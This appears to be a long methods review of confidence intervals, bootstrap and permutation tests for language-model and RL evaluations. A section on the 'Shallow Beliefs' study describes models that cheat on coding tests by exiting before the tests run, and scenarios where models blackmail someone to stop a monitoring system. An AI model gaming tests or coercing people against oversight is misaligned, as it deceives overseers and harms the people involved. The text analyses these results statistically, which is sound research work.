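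A simulation, where the true accuracy is known, can check how often 95% intervals contain it. One such simulation used 100 true accuracies drawn evenly between 0 and 1, with 200 sets of right-or-wrong answers for each accuracy and each test size (3, 10, 30 or 100 questions). At 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%, and both methods did worse on smaller tests.

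The main cause is that both methods estimate the standard error from the observed score. When a model scores close to 0% by bad luck or close to 100% by good luck, the estimated standard error shrinks, so the interval is narrowest when the score is furthest off. If a model answers all 30 questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0 / 30) = 0 and every bootstrap resample is also perfect, so both intervals have zero width. Bowyer and colleagues found zero-width intervals on real results from a 15-question AIME exam, along with others that extended above 100%.

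A zero-width interval misses the true accuracy unless that accuracy is exactly 0% or 100%. The simulation makes every number of correct answers equally likely, so 2 of every 101 simulated tests with 100 questions end in a perfect or zero score and produce such an interval. These tests account for most of the missing 2.5 points of coverage. With 30 questions, the share is 2 of every 31.

The normal interval's coverage therefore depends heavily on the model's true accuracy. By the binomial formula, coverage on 30 questions is about 94% when the true accuracy is 40%, but only 78% when it is 95%, because 21% of tests then end in a perfect score. Coverage is also 78% at a true accuracy of 5%, which is close to the 5.7% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2025. On the same exam, they report a score of 0.0 ± 0.0 for the untuned Qwen2.5-7B, which failed every question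 in all ten runs. This does not show that the model would fail every question of this kind.

### Three alternatives on one exam

Statisticians have better intervals for right-or-wrong scores:

- The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy θ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error computed from θ instead of from the observed score. This means solving |observed score − θ| = 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n) for its two ends.
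- The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. It leaves out a true accuracy if a score as high as the observed one, or as low, would have a probability below 2.5%.
- The beta-posterior interval is Bayesian. It begins with every accuracy equally likely and updates on the answers, which gives a Beta(1 + number right, 1 + number wrong) distribution. Its middle 95% is the interval.

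The table applies all of them to a 30-question exam with one answer per question. The last column shows the results for a model that answers every question correctly.

| Method | 12 of 30 correct | 30 of 30 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 22.5–57.5% | 100–100% |
| Bootstrap percentile | 23.3–56.7% | 100–100% |
| Wilson | 24.6–57.7% | 88.6–100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 22.7–59.4% | 88.4–100% |
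| Beta posterior | 24.5–57.8% | 88.8–99.9% |

With 12 correct answers, the choice of method moves each end of the interval by at most 3 percentage points, and every interval is at least 33 points wide. A better formula can't make up for the small number of questions. With 30 correct answers, the choice matters a great deal, because three of the methods give intervals that extend below 90% and the other two give a zero-width interval at 100%.

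Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or beta-posterior interval over Clopper-Pearson, whose guarantee of at least 95% coverage makes it wider than necessary. Their simulation somewhat favours the beta posterior, because they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. With narrower distributions, the Bayesian intervals became too wide on small tests, but their coverage generally stayed at or above that of the normal approximation.

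### When the normal approximation is good enough

Miller recommends CLT-based standard errors for any evaluation with "a large number of questions" and suggests that new evaluations have at least 1,000. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the CLT works with thousands of questions, though they deliberately avoid naming a cutoff. Their advice therefore conflicts with Miller's less than the papers' titles suggest. Miller's formulas also work for scores between 0 and 1 and extend easily to paired comparisons of models and to grouped questions.

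The reliability of the normal interval depends on how many answers fall into the rarer category, right or wrong, so the number of questions alone is an incomplete guide. At 40% accuracy, coverage is 94.8% with 100 questions. At 99% accuracy, it is only about 93% even with 1,000 questions, because the model is expected to make only ten mistakes. Miller's method is therefore safe for mid-range scores on tests of about 100 questions or more. Bowyer and colleagues are right about 30-question exams, and about much larger tests if the model fails or succeeds nearly every time. For a single right-or-wrong score, the Wilson interval works in all of these cases and takes no extra work.

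The three alternative formulas don't apply directly to the usual AIME evaluation. If a model answers each question 64 times, its score on a question can be any fraction from 0 to 1. Counting all 1,920 answers as independent would make the interval far too narrow. Miller's method can use the 30 question averages, but 30 is a small sample for it. For a related metric, the chance of at least one correct answer in several attempts, Bowyer and colleagues suggest but don't test a Bayesian model with separate levels for the language model and the questions.

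In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of two models answering the same questions, all the non-Bayesian intervals for the difference in accuracy also had coverage well below the nominal level on small tests. They recommend a Bayesian method that estimates both accuracies together with the correlation between the models' answers. If only the totals are available, they consider it reasonable to draw from each model's beta posterior separately and subtract the draws.

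None of these intervals covers variation between training runs, because Hochlehnert and colleagues tested one checkpoint per model. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* reports three training runs, whose scores had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. But three runs give a poor estimate of that spread, and runs of one method are little evidence of how much other methods vary.

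## Atari 100k: a few training runs on each of 26 games

Deep RL researchers began measuring the variation between training runs years before the AIME re-evaluation. They usually train a neural network from scratch to play a video game or move a simulated robot, and the same code can produce a good player with one seed and a poor one with another.

### Two groups of runs from the same algorithm

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained the TRPO algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the groups' average scores over the whole of training. The t-test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016, which looks like strong evidence that the groups used different algorithms.

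There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and a test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would give a significant result for about six of them. One striking split therefore shows that false alarms happen, but not how often. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer measured the rate in *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018). They drew two groups at random from 42 runs of another algorithm, DDPG, on the same task, tested the difference, and repeated this many times. All the runs came from one algorithm, so every significant result was a false alarm. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have unequal spreads, gave false alarms slightly more than 5% of the time, and the bootstrap about 10% of the time.

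Colas and colleagues also give an example of such an error. They compared five runs of DDPG with five more runs of the same code. Welch's test gave p = 0.031, and the bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564 points, so both methods falsely indicated a difference.

The bootstrap produces extra false alarms for two reasons. Its standard error is too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), which hardly matters for 50 questions but makes it 11% too small for five runs. The percentile interval also does not account for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from so few runs, whereas the t-test does, by requiring a difference of 2.31 standard errors instead of 1.96. For normally distributed scores, these two shortcomings together would produce a false-alarm rate of about 12%. Colas and colleagues advise against bootstrap tests with fewer than 20 runs.

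### 18,200 training runs

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues examined how much this noise had affected published comparisons. Their main case was Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows an algorithm only 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, in each of 26 Atari games. Researchers rescale the scores so that a random player scores 0 and an average human scores 1. Most papers had used three or five runs per game. They usually averaged the runs for each game and reported the median over games.

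Agarwal and colleagues trained six algorithms 100 times on every game, and one of them, DER, another 100 times. The 18,200 runs took the equivalent of 2,400 to 3,600 days on one graphics card. They repeatedly drew a few runs per game from the 100 to see how much the results of small studies would vary.

Several published rankings looked doubtful after this:

- OTR had a higher reported median than DER, but the larger sample suggested that DER may be the better algorithm.
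- CURL had also appeared to beat DER. However, its developers had reported the highest of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in the same way, it came out far above the published CURL results.
- On the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated movement tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to improve on.

The CURL comparison went wrong because of how CURL's developers chose the score, and more runs would not have corrected it. Small studies can also miss real gains. For example, the advantage of another algorithm, SPR, over DER was not significant with 5 to 15 runs but became significant with more.

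### Why the median misleads

With 26 games, the median is the average of the 13th and 14th highest scores. An algorithm could score zero on its 12 weakest games without changing the median.

The median is also biased when there are few runs. Suppose an algorithm always scores 0.2 on game A and 0.5 on game B, and scores either 0.4 or 1.2 on game C with equal probability. Its true averages are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so the true median is 0.5. With one run per game, the median is 0.4 half the time and 0.5 the other half, for an average of 0.45. Repeating the study many times would not remove this error, but using more runs per game would shrink it.

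In the Atari data, going from 5 to 100 runs per game changed SPR's expected median by 0.03, more than a third of its average lead of 0.08 over a version of the algorithm DrQ. This bias from using few runs differs in size and direction between algorithms, so it doesn't cancel when researchers compare them. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the median needs 50 to 100 runs per game on this benchmark, which is more than most research groups can run.

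### The interquartile mean and the probability of improvement

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean (IQM) instead. To calculate it, the analyst pools the runs from all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Here is an invented example with four games and two runs of each:

| Game | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 |
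| C | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.7 | 8.0 |

Discarding the two lowest scores (0.0 and 0.2) and the two highest (0.9 and 8.0) leaves 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, so the IQM is 0.475. The ordinary mean is 1.375, mostly because one run of game D scored 8.0. If that run had scored 1.0, the mean would be 0.5 and the IQM would be the same. The IQM also uses half of the runs, which makes it more stable than the median. SPR's expected IQM changed by 0.006 between 3 and 100 runs, compared with 0.05 for its median.

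The IQM's weakness is that it ignores how badly the worst quarter of runs went. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, use the mean partly because a measure of reliability has to include the failures. The same concern applies when the score is a target measure after RL fine-tuning, since the study may be looking for occasional collapses.

Agarwal and colleagues also suggest reporting the probability of improvement. For one game, this is the share of run pairs, one run from each algorithm, in which algorithm X beats algorithm Y, with ties counting as half. If X scores 3 and 5 and Y scores 2 and 4, X wins three of the four pairs, so the probability is 0.75. The analyst then averages these probabilities over games. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, the algorithm UCB-DrAC had only a 40 to 50% probability of beating PLR, which it was supposed to improve on. Many other claimed improvements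 had a probability of 50 to 70%.

A value of 60% means that X would win 60% of comparisons between single runs on a randomly chosen game. This is not the probability that X is better on average, which could be close to 100% with enough runs. The measure also does not reflect the size of the improvement.

### Redrawing runs within each game

The stratified bootstrap gives an interval for any of these summaries. It applies the bootstrap to each game separately:

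1. For each game, draw as many runs as the study has for that game, at random and with replacement.
2. Combine the redrawn runs from all the games and compute the IQM or another summary.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times. Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000 repetitions.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the 95% interval.

Drawing runs separately within each game keeps every game's weight the same in each resample. If runs were drawn from all games at once, a resample would sometimes include too many from easy games and too few from hard ones, adding variation unrelated to training.

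To measure coverage, Agarwal and colleagues treated the result from all 200 DER runs as the true value. They drew 10,000 smaller sets of runs, computed an interval from each, and counted how many contained that value. For summaries over all 26 games, coverage was close to 95% with 5 to 10 runs per game, but with three runs the intervals were too narrow. For the mean score on a single game, similar coverage took at least 20 to 30 runs, and many games were still below 95% with 30.

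With three runs of one game, the 95% percentile interval is the range from the lowest run to the highest. It misses the true mean whenever all three runs are above it or all three are below it, which happens a quarter of the time if scores are symmetric. Combining 26 games helps because the errors in estimating each game's spread largely average out. The next table shows the approximate coverage for a mean score if scores are normally distributed and have the same variance in every game.

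| Runs per game | One game | Average over 26 games |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 88% |
| 5 | 85% | 92% |
| 10 | 90% | 94% |
| 30 | 94% | 95% |

In most of the 26 games, DER's real scores were skewed, had extreme values or formed more than one cluster, so the single-game intervals are less reliable than they appear in the table.

Agarwal and colleagues also tried Efron's bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval, which shifts the two percentiles to allow for bias and skewness. In theory it is more accurate than the percentile interval, but it did worse with few runs. They don't explain why. A likely reason is that the method estimates the bias and skewness from the same few runs, so the corrections are noisy.

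The percentile interval still has poor coverage for high scores on small tests graded right or wrong, as the perfect AIME score showed. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding a few imaginary right and wrong answers before resampling fixed this.

### Whether ten runs are enough

Jordan and colleagues are much less optimistic about small samples. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 simple environments and treated the results as the truth. They then drew smaller samples and checked the bootstrap intervals against those results. The intervals became reliable at 10, 50 or 100 runs per environment, depending on how the environments were weighted. Jordan and colleagues advise against trusting the intervals below 100 runs. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands.

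The two groups disagree partly because they set different standards. Agarwal and colleagues checked ordinary 95% intervals for one algorithm. Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at the same time, so they raised the confidence level of each to about 99.96%. The ends of such an interval depend on the two or three most extreme of 10,000 resamples, where a small sample is least informative. Ten runs may therefore be enough for one algorithm's IQM over many games but not for ranking eight algorithms.

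Rare failures are a problem under either standard. If 5% of runs fail to learn, a set of ten runs contains no failures 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and resampling cannot add one, so the interval can be too narrow. *CRAX* (2026), which trained several algorithms 20 times on each of eight simulated tasks, gives an example. On two tasks, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from 20 because the first three happened to agree.

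The stratified bootstrap never resamples the games, so its interval covers new training runs on these 26 games but not performance on other games. In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues also resample the games on a longer Atari benchmark with 55 games, and the intervals become much wider.

D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, defend keeping the top level fixed. They test language-model agents on 15 phone apps, which they treat as the whole population of interest because they chose them by hand. They redraw everything below that level. In their simulations, redrawing only repeated attempts at the same task gave 17% coverage. Also redrawing the app's data and appearance raised coverage to 56%, and redrawing the tasks as well raised it to 95%.

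Their argument is valid for a claim about those 15 apps, just as Agarwal and colleagues' main intervals are valid for a claim about the 26 games. It doesn't support a claim that an algorithm learns faster in general. Resampling the games gives a better idea of the uncertainty in that broader claim, but the result is still approximate because Atari games are not a random sample of RL tasks.

### What language-model researchers adopted

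Deep RL researchers still use the stratified bootstrap, sometimes with very few runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) applies it to three runs on each of 56 Atari games. Agarwal and colleagues found that the intervals were too narrow with three runs.

Language-model researchers have adopted bootstrap resampling more readily than repeated training runs. D'Oro and colleagues modelled their method on Agarwal and colleagues' work, but they tested finished commercial models, so they used repeated attempts in place of training runs. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) studies RL training on an arithmetic puzzle with many valid solutions, but its bootstrap resamples 150 problems from a single training run. The 95% interval for the share of possible solutions the model found was 0.277 to 0.397 early in training and 0.079 to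 0.145 later. The decline in that run is clearly larger than chance would explain, but the intervals don't show whether another run would decline as much.

Some studies repeat the training, though usually only two or three times. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) repeated one configuration with a second seed, and the two runs differed by up to 2.1 points on most tests and by 4.0 on one. *Residual Advantage* (2026) trained each method with three seeds and reports the standard deviation, noting that this is not a confidence interval. A 95% t-interval from three runs extends about 2.5 standard deviations on each side of the mean.

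Three runs can be enough to detect a large effect. *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026), on models that check whether images match descriptions, reports an average gain of 3.51 points with a standard deviation of 0.27, which gives an interval of about 2.8 to 4.2 points. On MMMU, a broader test, the model lost 0.39 points with a standard deviation of 0.47. That loss is within noise, since its interval runs from about −1.6 to +0.8. These intervals treat the starting model's score as exact and ignore the choice of questions. The paper's main results also come from single runs.

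*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls any result from one seed "an anecdote". *What Broke & Why* (2026) accepts one seed for a measurement such as processing speed, if repeated batches give similar results, but not for a 2-point gain in accuracy from RL. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* recommends repeating one training run with a new seed before testing any changes to the recipe, to learn roughly how large a difference must be to exceed the variation between seeds.

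The main advantage of the Atari design is that each run of each game is trained separately, so three runs on 26 games give 78 independent results. Language-model researchers can't copy this, even if they use the same software, because they usually train a model once and then test it on many benchmarks. Three seeds and 26 benchmarks still give only three independent training runs. A lucky or unlucky seed can affect every benchmark score, so adding benchmarks doesn't make up for missing training runs.

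## Four or five training runs per condition: building a permutation floor

The t-intervals for three training runs assume that scores from repeated runs follow a normal distribution, and three runs are too few to check this. A permutation test doesn't need that assumption. Jose and Stastny (2026) used one in *Shallow Beliefs* to compare language models trained four or five times per condition.

Earlier work found that a model which learns to reward hack can also become harmful in unrelated situations, which is called emergent misalignment. A prompt that describes hacking as acceptable during training can prevent this, a method called inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny asked whether training the model on documents before RL could have the same effect. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour,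 a method called synthetic document finetuning (SDF). They then ran RL on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which a model could pass by cheating, for example by exiting the program before the tests ran.

The researchers scored each final model for misalignment by averaging ten measures. Eight were ratings from an automated audit of 101 scenarios, and two were rates of harmful behaviour in staged situations, such as blackmailing someone to stop them installing a monitoring system. The score measures a side effect of hacking rather than performance on the coding task, but it raises the same statistical problem as a target loss.

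SDF didn't prevent the misalignment. The four runs that began with SDF scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five ordinary reward-hacking runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

### From pooled scores to runs

The error bars in the paper's main chart are bootstrap intervals over evaluation scores pooled from all the runs in a condition. With 101 scenarios per run, five runs give about 500 scores.

Jose and Stastny acknowledge that pooling can understate the variation between runs, and in an appendix they repeat the analysis with each run's results averaged into one score. This leaves nine observations for the comparison with ordinary reward hackers. They also bootstrap the runs, but the permutation tests are better evidence because bootstrap intervals are unreliable with so few runs.

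These tests gave p = 0.008 both when comparing SDF reward hackers with ordinary reward hackers and when comparing them with reward hackers trained with inoculation prompts. The researchers note that this is the smallest p-value their numbers of runs allow. When they left out the blackmail measure, on which the SDF model had scored highly even before RL, the p-values were 0.016 and 0.024.

### Shuffling the labels

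The null hypothesis of a permutation test is that the condition makes no difference to the distribution of scores. If so, the runs are exchangeable, meaning that any assignment of the labels to the observed scores was as likely as the actual one. For two groups of separate runs, the steps are:

1. Compute the difference between the two groups' mean scores.
2. Pool the scores and divide them into two groups of the original sizes, ignoring the true labels.
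3. Compute the difference between the means of the new groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every possible split.
5. Count the splits, including the original one, whose difference is at least as large as the observed difference in either direction. Divide by the total number of splits to get the two-sided p-value.

A computer can check every split in a small study. Even ten runs against ten give only 184,756 splits. For larger studies, the analyst draws random splits instead, and the p-value calculation needs a small change. If b of m random splits match or beat the observed difference, the obvious estimate is b/m, which can be zero. The p-value from a full count is never zero, because the count includes the original labelling, which always matches the observed difference.

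Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation p-values should never be zero*, recommend including the original labelling in the count, which gives

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

If none of 999 random splits reaches the observed difference, the add-one formula gives p = (0 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.001. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that this formula is exact when the random splits are all different, none repeats the original, and there are no ties. If splits can repeat, the formula is slightly conservative.

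The correction matters most when the analyst draws few splits. permaverse's *On the exactness of permutation tests*, a guide to permutation-testing software, reports a simulation in which two groups of five observations were drawn from the same distribution and each test used 20 random splits. At the 5% level, the false-alarm rate was 8.8% with b/m and 4.3% with the add-one formula.

### A permutation floor for eight runs

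Suppose four runs of an old training recipe score 40, 44, 47 and 49 on a test, and four runs of a new recipe score 46, 50, 52 and 56. The means are 45 and 51, a difference of 6 points. There are 70 ways to divide eight scores into two labelled groups of four. The largest differences among them are:

| Difference in either direction | Splits with a difference this large or larger | p-value |
|---|---|---|
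| 7.5 | 2 | 0.029 |
| 6.5 | 4 | 0.057 |
| 6.0 (observed) | 8 | 0.11 |
| 5.5 | 10 | 0.14 |

Eight of the 70 splits give a difference at least as large as the observed 6 points, so the gain is within noise. Of the differences in the table, only 7.5 points has a p-value below 0.05. This is the permutation floor, the smallest shuffled difference that would be significant at the chosen level. If the floor is reported with the p-value, readers can see roughly how many points the result fell short by.

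The floor depends on the observed scores. If every run of the new recipe had scored 2 points higher, the difference would have been 8 points, but the floor would have risen to 8.5. Raising those runs by 4 points instead would give a difference of 10 and a floor of 10, which is just significant. With four runs per condition, a result is significant at the 5% level only if every run in one condition beats every run in the other. The floor is therefore not the smallest true effect the study could reliably detect, which would have to be estimated with a power analysis.

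The floor also applies only to the comparison that produced it. If a researcher reports the best of many checkpoints, each shuffle has to pick the best checkpoint again, which raises the floor.

"Permutation floor" has no settled meaning in the literature. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) calls a threshold of this kind a boundary. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), a preprint, uses "resolution floor" for the smallest p-value possible in a test with 10,000 random permutations, 0.0001. That limit depends on the number of permutations, so more computing time would lower it. Here "floor" always means a difference in scores.

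### The smallest attainable p-value

A small study has few possible relabellings. Their number determines the smallest attainable p-value, even when the analyst checks all of them and however large the observed difference is.

In studies with matched runs, relabelling means reversing the signs of the paired differences. If the runs in the example were matched in order, the differences would be 6, 6, 5 and 7 points. A sign-flip test averages these, then recomputes the average for every pattern of plus and minus signs. Four pairs have 2⁴ = 16 patterns, and only the all-plus and all-minus patterns give an average of at least 6 in absolute value, so p = 2/16 = 0.125. A paired t-test on the same differences gives p below 0.001, but it assumes the differences are normally distributed, and four are too few to confirm that.

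The table gives the limits for two-sided tests, assuming no ties.

| Design | Possible relabellings | Smallest attainable p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 runs against 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 against 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 4 against 5 | 126 | 0.008 |
| 5 against 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 3 pairs | 8 | 0.25 |
| 4 pairs | 16 | 0.125 |
| 5 pairs | 32 | 0.0625 |
| 6 pairs | 64 | 0.031 |

With equal groups, swapping the two groups reverses the sign of the difference but not its size, so the lowest possible count is two. With four runs against five, the opposite extreme usually gives a difference of another size, so the count can be one. All of Jose and Stastny's p-values fit this design, since 1/126, 2/126 and 3/126 round to 0.008, 0.016 and 0.024. Doubling the one-sided p-value, another common convention, would give 0.016 for their main result.

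The p-value of 0.008 means that the four SDF runs were the four highest of the nine. A gap ten times as large would have given the same p-value, so the individual run scores are a better guide to the size of the effect. The paper's stated limit doesn't apply to every pair of its conditions. Comparing the four SDF reward hackers with four SDF models trained on a secure version of the coding problems could not give a p-value below 0.029.

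These limits restrict how many comparisons a study can make. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. No result can pass the corrected threshold with seven comparisons at five runs per condition, or with two comparisons at four runs per condition.

The tests also don't show how much of the gap RL caused. Without the blackmail measure, the SDF model scored 0.298 before RL and 0.432 after it, while the ordinary model rose from 0.265 to 0.298. The gap was 0.033 before RL and 0.134 after it, so about a quarter of the final gap already existed before RL. Jose and Stastny claim that SDF amplifies the misalignment caused by hacking. That claim concerns the other three quarters, but their test compares only the final scores.

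The four SDF runs also appear to start from the same SDF-trained model. If so, they show how much results vary between RL runs from that model, but not how much they would vary if someone repeated the SDF stage. There is good evidence that this SDF model became more misaligned than the ordinary one, but weaker evidence that SDF generally has this effect.

### Three seeds can never pass

Researchers sometimes treat a non-significant permutation test as caution when significance was impossible. Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, a single-author preprint on small image and text classifiers rather than RL, proposes a protocol for judging improvements of one or two points:

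1. Train the old and new versions with the same random seed, and subtract their scores. Repeat for several seeds.
2. Compute a BCa bootstrap interval for the average difference.
3. Run a sign-flip test with random signs and the add-one rule.
4. Claim an improvement only if the whole interval is above zero and p is below 0.05.

Du tested the protocol with three seeds on eight comparisons, and none qualified as an improvement. In one comparison on news headlines, the new version gained 1.03 points on average, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.20. An unpaired t-test gave p = 0.003, but the sign-flip test gave p = 0.24.

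Three pairs can't give an exact p-value below 0.25, so the protocol would not accept even a 50-point gain that appeared with every seed. Du nevertheless presents its refusals as a deliberate safeguard against overclaiming. The reported p-values of 0.24 are slightly below 0.25 only because Du sampled the sign patterns at random instead of listing all eight.

With exactly five seeds, the protocol has no power at the 0.05 level because the smallest exact p-value is 0.0625, although Du also suggests that five or more seeds give reasonable power to detect moderate effects. Random sampling can hide this limit. With 1,000 random sign patterns, sampling error would bring an exact p-value of 0.0625 below 0.05 about one time in 20. The test needs at least six seeds to reach an exact p-value below 0.05, and with six, all the differences must point the same way.

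The bootstrap half of the rule, by contrast, is too lenient. If the new version wins with all three seeds, every resampled average is positive, so the interval is always above zero. When the two versions are equally good, this happens by chance one time in eight, so a researcher who dropped the sign-flip test would claim false improvements at least 12.5% of the time.

The experiment doesn't show that the t-test's significant results were wrong either. Du had changed the training method in those comparisons, so the gains may be real. To check for false alarms, Du also made two comparisons between identical versions, but both versions used the same seeds, so every difference was exactly zero and every test gave p = 1. A useful check would compare groups of runs that differ only in their seeds, as Colas and colleagues did.

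With so few runs, pairing by seed needs a specific justification. Pairing reduces noise if a seed that helps one version tends to help the other. In RL fine-tuning, two models sampling their own answers may diverge soon after the first updates, so sharing a seed may do little to make their scores similar. With five runs per condition, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.008 without pairing and 0.0625 with it. If the seeds barely matter, the unpaired test is the better choice, as long as the researcher chooses it before seeing the results.

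### Reversing signs for whole families of tasks

The same arithmetic applies when the units are test tasks rather than training runs. In *FDE-Bench*, Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 136 tasks that involved setting up or repairing software deployments. The tasks belong to 14 families, and tasks in the same family share much of their structure, so their results aren't independent.

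Ding and colleagues therefore use a sign-flip test that treats each family as one unit. They sum the paired differences within each family, then randomly flip the sign of each family's total.

Fourteen families have 2¹⁴ = 16,384 sign patterns, few enough for a computer to list. Gemini-3.6-Flash solved 75.0% of the tasks, and the smaller Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite solved 52.9%. Only 24 patterns gave a difference at least as large as the one between these two models, so p = 0.0015. Claude-Sonnet-5 solved 72.8%, and 9,728 patterns gave a difference at least as large as Gemini-3.6-Flash's lead over it, so p = 0.59 and that lead is within noise.

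With 14 families, the smallest attainable p-value is 2/16,384, or about 0.0001. Each family in which the two models solve equally many tasks doubles that minimum, because reversing the sign of a zero difference changes nothing. Families range from three tasks to 18, and the largest can dominate the total, so the evidence may depend on fewer than 14 families.

Each model tried each task only once. The test includes the resulting noise but can't separate it from real differences in ability.

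### Adding runs until the difference is clear

A researcher with four runs per condition and an unclear result may want to add more runs. Repeating an ordinary test after each batch and stopping once p falls below 0.05 raises the false-alarm rate, because each test is another chance of a false alarm. With five equally spaced tests on normally distributed data, the rate would be about 14%.

Mathieu and colleagues designed AdaStop to allow repeated looks. They wanted to know how many runs a deep RL comparison needs, after finding that 11 of 18 papers on simulated robot tasks at one 2022 conference used only three to five. The researcher decides in advance how many runs each algorithm gets per look and the maximum number of looks. For two algorithms, each look has these steps:

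1. Train both algorithms the planned number of times and add the new scores to the earlier ones.
2. Shuffle the labels within each batch of runs and compute the difference for each shuffle.
3. Drop the shuffles that would already have crossed the threshold at an earlier look.
4. Set a threshold that only a small share of shuffles reach. This share is about 5% divided by the maximum number of looks, plus any allowance that earlier looks couldn't use.
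5. Stop if the observed difference exceeds the threshold. Otherwise continue to the next look.

AdaStop recalculates its threshold, a permutation floor, each time it checks the results, and spreads the 5% error rate across all the checks. When it compares more than two algorithms, it uses the largest difference among all the comparisons in each shuffle, which limits the chance of even one false alarm.

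The smallest attainable p-value limits how early such a study can stop. With four runs per look and five looks, the first look has an error allowance of only 0.01. Four runs against four can't produce a p-value below 0.029, so no result can end the study at that look. With five runs per look and six looks, the allowance is 0.0083, just above the minimum p-value of 0.0079 for five runs against five. Mathieu and colleagues used this second plan to compare four algorithms on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. After five runs each, they could separate SAC from the other three.

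To measure power, they repeatedly drew runs from published scores of SAC and another algorithm, TD3. With four runs per algorithm at each look and at most five looks, AdaStop detected the difference 82% of the time and used about 12 runs per algorithm on average. Colas and colleagues had needed 15 runs per algorithm for 80% power with fixed-size tests. The saving is modest, and a study may still need the maximum of 20 runs per algorithm.

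AdaStop saves the most training runs when the difference between algorithms is large. In the comparison of four algorithms, the decisions that used the full budget of 30 runs were those where the test detected no difference. The test shows only that the differences between these pairs are within noise, although Mathieu and colleagues describe such pairs as performing equally.

### When shuffling is not justified

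Exchangeability can fail because of how researchers carried out the runs. If all the old recipe's runs used one type of graphics card and all the new recipe's runs used another, a significant result could come from the recipe or the hardware. Discarding failed runs from only one condition also breaks exchangeability. For paired runs, the sign-flip test requires that, if the change in recipe has no effect, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative by any given amount.

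The permutation test's null hypothesis is that the two conditions have identical distributions of scores, but researchers usually want to know whether the means differ. *Prepivoted permutation tests* (2021) warns that practitioners often confuse these two questions. If two recipes have the same average but different spreads, the test could find a difference more than 5% of the time, even in a carefully run study.

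Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, show that this can badly inflate false alarms about the mean when the groups differ in both variance and size. The problem is worst when the smaller group is more variable, because shuffling moves its extreme scores into the larger group, where averaging dilutes them. If the smaller group's standard deviation is three times the larger group's, a large-sample approximation gives a false-alarm rate of about 7% for four runs against five and about 25% for five runs against 20.

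In *Shallow Beliefs*, the smaller group varied more. The four SDF runs covered a range of 0.18, and the five ordinary runs covered a range of 0.11. If the true spreads had the same ratio, the false-alarm rate would be about 6%, so unequal variance is unlikely to explain why the two groups don't overlap.

The usual remedy is studentization, dividing the difference by its estimated standard error in the original data and in every shuffle. *Randomization Inference* (2024) explains that the studentized test remains exact if the distributions are identical and becomes valid for comparing means as samples grow. In simulations with 100 earnings records from men and women, shifted so that both groups had the same mean, the test's false-alarm rate stayed close to the intended level.

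Studentization helps less with the usual handful of runs. Its guarantee for means depends on large samples, and it doesn't lower the smallest attainable p-value. If both conditions have the same number of runs, it doesn't change the p-value, because a split with a larger difference always has a larger studentized difference too. Using equal numbers of runs therefore provides much of the same protection.

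Using equal numbers of runs per condition doesn't protect against rare extreme results. Mathieu and colleagues simulated one algorithm with normally distributed scores and another that scored slightly lower 90% of the time and much higher the other 10%, so that the means were equal. With five runs per look and up to five looks, AdaStop reported a difference in as many as 20% of the simulated studies. The reverse case is an RL recipe that usually works slightly better than the old one but occasionally collapses. A significant permutation test could then correctly indicate that the recipes behave differently, even though the average target loss is zero.

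## Ninety-six episodes with known true reward: intervals for the proxy gain and the target loss

A claim of reward hacking usually combines a proxy gain and a target loss, and both estimates tend to come from the same answers. The permutation tests on training runs each covered only one score. The preprint *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment well suited to testing both changes together, because a program can compute its target exactly.

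### Explaining an access decision

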